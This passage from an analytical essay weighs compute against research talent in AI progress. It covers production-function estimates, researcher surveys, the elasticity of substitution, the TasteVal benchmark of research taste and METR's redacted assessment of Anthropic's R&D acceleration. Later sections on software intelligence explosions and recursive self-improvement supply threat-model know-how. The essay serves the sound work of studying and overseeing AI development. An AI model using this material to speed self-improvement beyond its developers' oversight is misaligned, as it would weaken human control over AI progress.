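The formula fits measures of what AI systems can do less well than it fits patents and papers. Douglas and Verstyuk built an index from 8,858 combinations of tasks and datasets, and measured progress separately in language modelling, image recognition and computer chess. These benchmark measures doubled about every 2.5 to 3 years, rather than every ten. R², the share of the variation that the formula explains, is 0.93 for patents and 0.88 for papers, but 0.73 for the index and 0.66 for image recognition. Even the higher figures are modest evidence, since any two series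 that rise steadily for decades will fit each other reasonably well.

Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that AI took a growing share of the world's computing, but they calculate K as if the share were constant. Nvidia's revenue equalled 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18% in 2022. If AI compute doubled every six months, as the compute for notable training runs did over that period, then α = 0.20 implies that output doubles every 2.5 years, close to the benchmark record. Stanford HAI reports that the compute behind notable models has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which would double output about every 2.9 years. But adjusting for AI's growing share makes the formula fit worse for papers.

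The choice of α matters more than any of this, and staff account for a much smaller share of spending at AI developers than in the research industry as a whole. In 2025, staff made up about 25% of combined spending on staff and R&D compute at MiniMax, and about 28% at Z.ai. Treating those shares as Douglas and Verstyuk treated the industry's would put α at 0.72 to 0.75, and the same growth in compute would then multiply output about 13 times in a decade instead of doubling it. The research industry in the national statistics also includes drug testing and much other work that needs little computing. And when a lab rents chips from a cloud company, the rent is excluded from the lab's value added because it counts as a purchase from another firm, which makes wages look like a larger share of what research needs.

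MiniMax and Z.ai are only two companies, and their spending may not match what each input contributes. But Douglas and Verstyuk's method also assumes that spending matches contribution. It also requires that doubling both inputs exactly doubles output, and that α stayed the same for fifty years. A constant α seems unlikely, given that computing moved from room-sized computers to rented data centres over that period.

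The AI winters don't stand out in these data, but the test could hardly have detected them. K covers all American computing and L covers all computer scientists, so neither would fall much when DARPA cut its AI grants. Before 2000 the series also has only one value per decade, so a slump from 1974 to 1980 could fall between two data points.

### Asking the researchers

Researchers know things about their work that national statistics don't record, such as which projects they gave up and why. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey that the think tank CSET ran in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT was released. CSET received 410 complete and 123 partial responses from people working on AI in the United States, about two thirds of them academics.

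When the respondents considered the project that was their biggest contribution to their field, 90% called specialised knowledge, talent or skills very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. If their current project's budget doubled, 52% would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers, and about a fifth would first buy compute. They had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute.

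However, the same people ranked compute first for the field as a whole. When asked about the past decade, 59% strongly agreed that more compute had driven AI progress, compared with 47% for data, 32% for more researchers and 31% for better algorithms. They expected algorithms (53%) to matter more than compute (40%) in the next decade.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* covers a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which had 2,778 respondents from six leading AI conferences and journals. On average, they thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed the past decade's progress most, and halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have slowed it least. This agrees with CSET respondents' view of the past decade, although people often cite the two surveys as conflicting.

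The wording of the question on computing costs probably favoured compute. Respondents imagined having half as much of each of the other inputs, but for computing they imagined that costs had fallen half as far on a logarithmic scale. If the cost of a calculation had really fallen by a factor of 32, they would imagine it falling by only the square root of 32, or about 5.7, which would leave computing 5.7 times as expensive as it really was. That is a bigger loss than halving an input, so a respondent who thought the inputs equally important should still have ranked computing first.

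Some respondents may not have understood the question. An unexpectedly large number answered that halving an input would have made no difference, or that it would have wiped out all progress. Opinions about every input varied widely, and the averages were fairly close.

Both surveys also had problems with their samples. AI Impacts heard from 15% of the people it contacted, and CSET heard from fewer than 2% of the roughly 31,000 people on its contact list. Neither survey gives much idea of what people at frontier labs thought, because they make up a tiny part of the field. The exception is that the CSET respondents who used the most compute worried most about getting enough of it and were also more likely to make it their top spending priority.

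Most published research needs few chips. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) reports that accepted papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build on, used a median of four GPUs. A few projects used far more, which raised the mean to 46. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examined 13,921 papers on language processing and found that computing power was far more concentrated than citations and added little to explaining which papers other researchers cited. An academic who can do a good project on four GPUs has good reason to want another colleague more than another chip, but these findings don't show how Anthropic should spend its next billion dollars.

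Newer surveys haven't settled the matter. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports a 2024 survey round that focuses on when AI will match human abilities and how dangerous it might be. According to Futurism's *Tip the Scales*, a survey of 475 researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence found that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. But that is a prediction about how far compute can take the field, and someone could agree with it and still believe that compute caused most of the progress so far.

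*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with researchers about the obstacles to AI that does AI research. Compute came up as a limit in 11 interviews, while one participant described human time as "a very key constraint on progress". Outsiders can't easily check either view. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that no public evidence establishes how far a shortage of compute holds back frontier research.

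### Inputs that move together

These results disagree partly because they cover different things, and all of them can be roughly right about their own subject. Mertens and colleagues explain the test scores of finished models, Douglas and Verstyuk explain the output of a whole field over decades, and CSET mainly asked people about their own projects. A chip shortage that would ruin a frontier training run might make no difference to a paper on a better way of evaluating translations.

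But they share a problem that better questions wouldn't solve, which is that money, talent and compute tend to end up together, and a success brings more of each. Suppose two labs start out equal, and one finds a method that makes its training three times as efficient. Its next model is clearly better, which attracts customers and investors, and within a year the lab can afford ten times as much compute as its rival. Combined with the method, that gives it 30 times its rival's effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, the chips account for 68% of the lead and the method for 32%, even though the lab could never have afforded the extra chips without the method.

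These events could also happen in the reverse order. A lab with a rich owner buys ten times as many chips, good researchers join because they want to use them, and their experiments lead to the threefold improvement. The final records would look the same, and a regression would divide the credit in the same way, even though the first lab's progress started with an insight and the second's with money.

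Economists have known about this difficulty at least since 1944, when Jacob Marschak and William Andrews showed why one can't find a production function just by comparing firms' inputs with their output. A manager who learns that the firm has become more productive will buy more machines and hire more people. The most productive firms then have the most inputs, so anyone who compares inputs with output will credit the inputs with some of the output that came from higher productivity. Douglas and Verstyuk give this as their reason for taking α from payrolls, though that meant accepting the assumptions about wages instead.

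Including ν in the regression helps a little. If one company always has better researchers than another, ν absorbs the difference, so it doesn't distort the estimate for compute. But if a company's researchers improve as it grows, or if it saves its best methods for its largest models, the regression attributes part of that improvement to compute. Studying the major developers separately doesn't remove the problem, because success has compounded most at those companies.

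To separate the effects of these inputs, researchers need a change in one of them that didn't result from success or failure in AI. Developers can test compute and insight with controlled training runs, but nobody can test talent by randomly assigning good and bad researchers to labs. American visa lotteries come closest, because for years they determined by chance which employers could bring in some of their foreign hires. Economists have used the results to study firms in other industries, but the leading AI labs are too few, and hire too many people in other ways, for a lottery to reveal much about them.

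Export controls provide another partial test, because the American government restricted chip sales to China for political reasons, not because Chinese models were poor. DeepSeek still came close to the frontier, which suggests that the ability to compete doesn't depend on compute alone. But the company had bought many of its chips before the rules tightened, and the shortage gave it an unusually strong reason to work on efficiency. An American lab with plenty of chips might have found the same ways to save compute if it had needed them as badly.

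## Can more researchers, human or artificial, make up for scarce compute?

DeepSeek's engineers made up for slow connections between their chips with better software. Researchers who are short of compute can also test ideas on smaller models, choose experiments more carefully, or stop a run early when it is going badly. But eventually they have to train a model to find out whether an idea works. How far a lab can replace compute with people depends on how many of these experiments its researchers can avoid.

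Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), which measures how much buyers change their mix of two inputs when the relative price changes. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute and labs respond by using 2% more compute per researcher, σ is 2. If labs use only 0.5% more, σ is 0.5, and the two inputs are poor substitutes for each other.

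A formula called CES, for constant elasticity of substitution, connects σ with output:

I = [αK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here I is the research input in the law of idea production, K is the compute available for experiments, L is research labour, and α is the weight on compute. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes K^α L^(1−α), the form Douglas and Verstyuk used.

Suppose researchers and compute both start at 1 and have equal weight, and a lab then expands its research staff tenfold without adding compute. If σ is 2, its research input rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)², or 4.3. If σ is 0.5, it rises to 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/10), or only 1.8.

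| Researchers, with compute fixed | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 4.3× | 3.2× | 1.8× |
| 100 times as many | 30× | 10× | 1.98× |
| No limit on numbers | no limit | no limit | 2× |

When σ is below 1, fixed compute limits research no matter how many researchers are added. In the last column, the first tenfold increase in researchers achieves most of what is possible.

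### One set of data, two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of four labs. Their data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. If labs keep their research costs down, the CES formula implies that

ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/p) + a constant

where w is the wage and p is the price of compute. The slope of a line through the data is then an estimate of σ.

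The best wage figures came from financial statements, which cover DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, while it was a nonprofit. Whitfill and Wu filled the gaps with job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They estimated the price of compute from what cloud companies charged for the chips each lab was probably using, converted into FLOP per dollar. The headcounts include all staff. Whitfill and Wu had no time series for research compute, so they assumed that every lab always used a third as much compute for research as for training, because The Information had reported that ratio for OpenAI in 2024.

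The baseline estimate of σ is 2.58, which would make researchers a very good replacement for compute. A second estimate counts experiments instead of FLOP. If researchers learn mainly from runs close in size to the largest models, their progress depends on how many such runs a lab has the compute for, and each run takes more compute every year. This change lowers the estimate to −0.10. The formula doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

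The same facts can support both answers. In an invented example, the price of compute halves while a lab's wages and staff stay the same. The lab buys six times as much research compute, and its largest models also become six times as big. If compute is counted in FLOP, its price halved and the lab used six times as much per researcher, so σ is ln 6 ÷ ln 2, or 2.58. If compute is counted in large experiments, its price tripled, because each experiment takes six times as much compute at half the price. The lab still runs as many large experiments as before, so σ is zero.

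The assumption about research compute comes close to deciding the second answer in advance. If a lab's research compute is always a third of its training compute, the number of frontier-sized experiments it can run never changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The ratio itself is also doubtful, because Denain and Wu's figures for OpenAI point to far more research compute. (The two sources may define training differently.)

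The baseline estimate is also uncertain. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers it to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could easily be below 1. A different way of calculating compute prices lowers it to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe all their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 implies a hard ceiling on what more researchers can achieve with fixed compute, while the baseline implies none. The data are only 27 yearly observations from a period when wages, chip purchases and enthusiasm for AI all rose together.

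### Is the bottleneck weaker than it looks?

The value of σ matters most for a possible *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems improve AI algorithms, the improved systems do better research, and progress accelerates without new hardware. Epoch AI argued that a shortage of compute would soon stop such a process. It had no estimate of σ for AI research, so it cited an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing.

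In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calculates that if compute and research labor have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.7, software progress can reach only around six times its present speed, even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. Estimates from across the economy give ceilings between 2 and 100 times. Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible. He argues that brilliant researchers could do much more with the same chips, from designing far better experiments to improving every part of the software, while a washing machine factory offers few comparable opportunities.

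The factory estimates also come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and they measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that a lab would progress six times as fast if all its researchers were as good as its best one. Economists find higher values of σ over longer periods, because firms eventually reorganise to use the workers they have. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise in days or weeks.

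Better algorithms can also relieve the shortage directly. If a lab halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, it can run twice as many experiments on such models with the same chips. A sceptic can reply that the lab's largest models benefit equally, so the number of experiments near the frontier stays the same. Davidson answers that over the past decade the largest runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments has fallen, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down.

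That answer is weaker than it seems. The field gained many researchers over the same decade, and they could have made up for the lost experiments. Also, if inventions such as the Transformer become more valuable with scale, part of the measured progress came from growth in compute, which a software explosion would not have.

One reader objected to how both sides use the formula, because the result depends on which input is scarce at the start. For a lab with today's chips and a single slow researcher, the calculation that gives a real lab a ceiling of six would give much the same ceiling. Even billions of brilliant colleagues could then make the lab only a few times faster, which is absurd. Extra researchers will help less than the equal-weights table suggests if labs are already short of compute relative to people, and more if they are short of people. Davidson's preferred ceilings depend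 on the same starting point.

Davidson settles on a σ between about 0.83 and 1, and expects compute to matter little until research labour has grown by several orders of magnitude. The formula supports this only loosely, since a thousandfold increase in labour multiplies research by about 32 if σ is 1 but by about 10 if it is 0.83. Davidson gives a 10 to 40% chance of a software explosion, meaning that effective training compute grows at least 100,000-fold in under a year on existing hardware.

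These calculations also use a single L for labour, which combines different kinds of work. Thomas Kwa of the AI evaluation nonprofit METR argues that faster coding has limited value if other work holds it up, though his colleagues partly disagree. If researchers spend half their time coding and half deciding what to do and studying the results, and each kind of work has to wait for the other, even instant coding will at most double their output.

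### Researchers bought by the FLOP

A lab that uses AI systems as researchers can turn compute into labour. Whitfill and Wu write the total as

L = H + A × K_run / c

H is the number of human researchers, K_run is the compute set aside for running AI researchers, and c is the compute that one of them needs with the starting algorithms. A is again algorithmic efficiency, so a lab that doubles it can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. (The formula assumes that an AI researcher is a perfect replacement for a human one, which current systems are not.)

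Labs can therefore now buy part of what counted as talent by buying compute. They have always had to divide their chips between training, experiments and customers, and now they can also use them to run AI researchers. If AI systems did all the research, a lab that doubled its chips could run twice as many experiments and twice as many researchers to plan them. In the CES formula, that doubles the research input whatever σ is. With a fixed human staff, doubling the chips would multiply the research input by only 1.4 at a σ of 1. If AI systems did all the research, a limit on chips, such as an export ban, would also limit the number of researchers a lab could run.

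Using AI researchers makes a company's accounts harder to interpret. If the company stops hiring and spends the money on running AI researchers instead, the wage share that Douglas and Verstyuk relied on falls, even though the company may be doing more research than before.

Skill is also easier to test in artificial researchers than in human ones, because anyone with access to a model can give it the same problem repeatedly without it remembering its earlier attempts.

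### A test of research taste

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures research taste, a part of skill that analysts had mostly left to expert guesses. Research taste is the ability to choose experiments worth running and draw the right conclusions from them. It matters when compute is scarce because a researcher who needs half as many GPU hours to reach a result has, in effect, twice as many chips.

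TasteVal consists of eight tasks in AI research, such as preparing training data or fine-tuning a model. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that models can't train on the answers, but they published a similar one that they didn't use. The goal is to pick the best 500 million tokens for training a small model from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages.

To separate taste from programming ability, they split the work between two agents. The one under test, the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. The other, always Anthropic's Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 and reports the results. The Researcher then decides what to try next, and the cycle repeats until it has used 40 GPU hours or five days have passed. It can see each attempt's score on one set of data, but the final score comes from another set that it never sees.

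Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts worked under the same limits and with the same coding agent, after 4 to 16 paid hours of reading about the subject. At least two experts attempted each task, and the models were compared with the best attempt. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best human. If the best human needed all 40 GPU hours to reach a score, a model with that advantage would need about 17.

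The 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37 because the advantage varied widely from task to task. Opus 5.5 refused to do one of the eight tasks, so its figure is based on the other seven, but comparing everyone on those seven gives nearly the same result, 2.25. An average of three experts attempted each task, so the best human attempt is a respectable standard but far from the best the field could offer.

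Efficiency has also improved, doubling every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months since. But the quality of the final results, regardless of the compute used, has doubled only every 14.6 months throughout. Recent models have mainly become much faster at reaching a good answer.

TasteVal doesn't test the choice of which problem to work on, though this may be the most valuable part of taste. The choice is hard to test because even experts disagree about it. In Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, models pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The best model matched the benchmark's answers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing.

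The tasks are also much tidier than research at a frontier lab. They have a clear score that usually takes less than ten minutes to compute, and none needs more than one GPU. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the fall could be due to chance, and the human experts Opus was compared with had been allowed to see their scores.

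None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new idea. Most of the efficient ones combined published methods, sometimes with a modification. The human submissions didn't contain a new idea either, so 40 GPU hours may favour known methods. The best humans were still better at judging whether a result was meaningful. They began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs and later ignored any gain smaller than that variation, while Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

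One part of the study directly tests whether more thinking can substitute for experimental compute. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, it used experimental compute an estimated 1.38 times as efficiently, though the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is also consistent with no gain. By my rough arithmetic, the extra thinking would be poor value here.

The extra thinking cost roughly $140 per attempt, while using 1.38 times as many GPU hours would have added only about $38. But a frontier experiment can cost thousands of times as much as one on a single GPU, and the extra thinking needn't cost any more. Extra thinking is therefore most likely to be worth the money where compute is scarcest.

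AI labour is already cheap compared with human labour. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including GPU time, while an attempt by a human expert cost $9,123, most of it presumably salary.

### How much faster is Anthropic moving?

TasteVal covers small, separate tasks, but METR has tried to measure how AI affects a whole company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

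METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR thought 1.3 or 3 times as fast was also plausible. The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one measure of general ability. Anthropic's models had gained points on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

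Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, which METR suggested could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone could be read as a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but that the unreleased models make this reading hard to defend.

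Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it, with other causes more important in late 2025. If that share is right, AI alone would have raised the pace about 1.7-fold.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much research labour a doubling would require. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment. Progress comes from both training compute and better methods, so if training compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about METR's figures. If labour and experimental compute matter equally and σ is 1, that takes four to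 nine times as much labour. Because ideas also get harder to find, Cotra guesses that the present figure is around ten. This figure refers to researchers working ten times as fast, which is worth more than having ten times as many.

The answer depends on σ. If σ is about 0.7, the manufacturing figure, labour would have to grow roughly 5- to 25-fold. If it is 0.5, no amount of labour would be enough, because the ceiling is 2. METR's finding is therefore some evidence against a very low σ in AI research, but it is not conclusive, because AI systems with better taste also get more out of the same experimental compute.

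Anthropic's employees have informally reported a speed-up of about 12 from internal models, which fits Cotra's estimate surprisingly well. Such reports deserve caution. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it considered the company's staff survey weak evidence because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people have difficulty judging their own speed-up.

### What Anthropic removed

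The public can check only part of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and state which findings depended on that evidence. METR added that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

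Cotra says the missing material includes METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration, and Mowshowitz says it includes METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. An outsider would need these parts to estimate σ or judge whether the acceleration will last.

In August 2026 Anthropic publicly reported that AI had made its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, in which the central estimate was just below two and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was accurate, but "about two" would have been more informative to readers without access to the private version.

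A doubling matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold, which the company meets when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 2026 were low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic's share prospectus warned that the company "may imminently meet" it. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models."

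The policy allows either basis. METR's estimate concerns progress that Anthropic had already made, while an expected speed-up is a forecast, and outsiders have even less evidence to check it against.

### Easier to measure, harder to see

A company that uses AI researchers can measure inputs that used to go almost entirely unrecorded, as when two engineers talked in a corridor. It knows how many tokens its AI researchers generated, which experiments they proposed, what each experiment cost and how it turned out. It can also give last month's model and this month's the same problem and compare their research taste.

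Outsiders have few clues to a lab's research capacity, and headcounts, conference papers and career histories are becoming less informative as AI systems do more of the work. Engineers spread know-how when they change jobs, but a company's best internal model stays in the company. Outsiders can run tests like TasteVal on released models, but those models may be months behind the ones doing the research. Even an accurate figure for a lab's total compute doesn't show how much of it is running AI researchers.

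The records used to measure these inputs are also valuable to competitors. A chart showing which kinds of AI research produce results would help a rival decide how to use its own chips. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason to hide the best evidence, and regulators or evaluators who want it will need access to the company.

### Can the acceleration sustain itself?

The term *recursive self-improvement* often refers to AI that improves AI. METR (2026) points out that some people use it for any such feedback, while others reserve it for feedback above a certain strength. Some feedback clearly exists already, but people dispute whether it is strong enough to keep accelerating progress even if the supply of chips stops growing.

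Whether more AI researchers can make up for fixed compute depends on σ and the returns to research effort, r = λ/β. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. This speeds up research, but it also makes the next idea harder to find. If σ is above 1, progress eventually accelerates when r is greater than 1. If σ is 1 and labour has half the weight, r must be greater than 2, because research input grows only half as fast as labour. If σ is below 1, the fixed compute eventually stops the acceleration unless ideas get easier to find over time, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

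If λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, then r is 2. If the first doubling of efficiency takes eight months and σ is well above 1, the next two doublings take about 6.7 and 5.7 months, and the formula gives infinite efficiency after a little over four years, though physical limits would intervene long before then. If σ is 1, every doubling takes eight months. If σ is below 1, the doublings eventually take longer and longer. The same returns to research can thus lead to an explosion, steady growth or a slowdown, depending on σ, for which Whitfill and Wu have two estimates, 2.58 and roughly zero.

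The returns themselves are just as uncertain, as Erdil and colleagues found. Using a different approach, Cunningham and colleagues calculated that progress would sustain itself if each additional ECI point raised research effort by more than about 15%. From reported speed-ups, they estimated that each point raises it by only about 9%. They left research taste for later work.

Jaffe and Sherburn account for gains in how efficiently AI uses experimental compute. On TasteVal, this efficiency has recently doubled every 4.6 ECI points, or grown about 15% per point. If frontier research benefits equally and AI directs all of it, progress sustains itself across most of the range of values that Cunningham and colleagues considered plausible. But if a third of research spending still goes to staff, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take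 more than about 30% of spending. At MiniMax and Z.ai, staff still accounted for about a quarter of research spending in 2025, which is closer to the one-third case than to full automation.

AI research may be fully automated soon. In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, put the chance of AI research without any human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. When Jaffe and Sherburn also entered their trend into the AI Futures Model, using forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's assumptions, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that the unmeasured parts of taste improve as quickly as the measured ones.

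Time could limit progress even if compute doesn't. Forethought calls the months needed to train each new generation of models a major obstacle to a software explosion, along with the limit on parallel experiments. More efficient algorithms could shorten training runs, but a lab that uses its efficiency gains to train faster can't also use them to train a more capable model.

Experts haven't agreed on an answer. At a CSET workshop in July 2025, they disagreed about how likely a rapid acceleration was, and some observers regarded AI in research as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. That comparison has become harder to defend since METR's assessment, at least for Anthropic, because few software tools have come close to doubling a leading company's rate of progress in a year.

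But a doubled rate of progress isn't yet an explosion, because a large increase in AI labour could speed up research once, after which progress would slow again as the easier ideas ran out. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If the feedback is self-sustaining, the rate should still be rising in later assessments without faster growth in compute. If the rate settles near double its earlier level, just keeping it there may take more chips and more AI labour.
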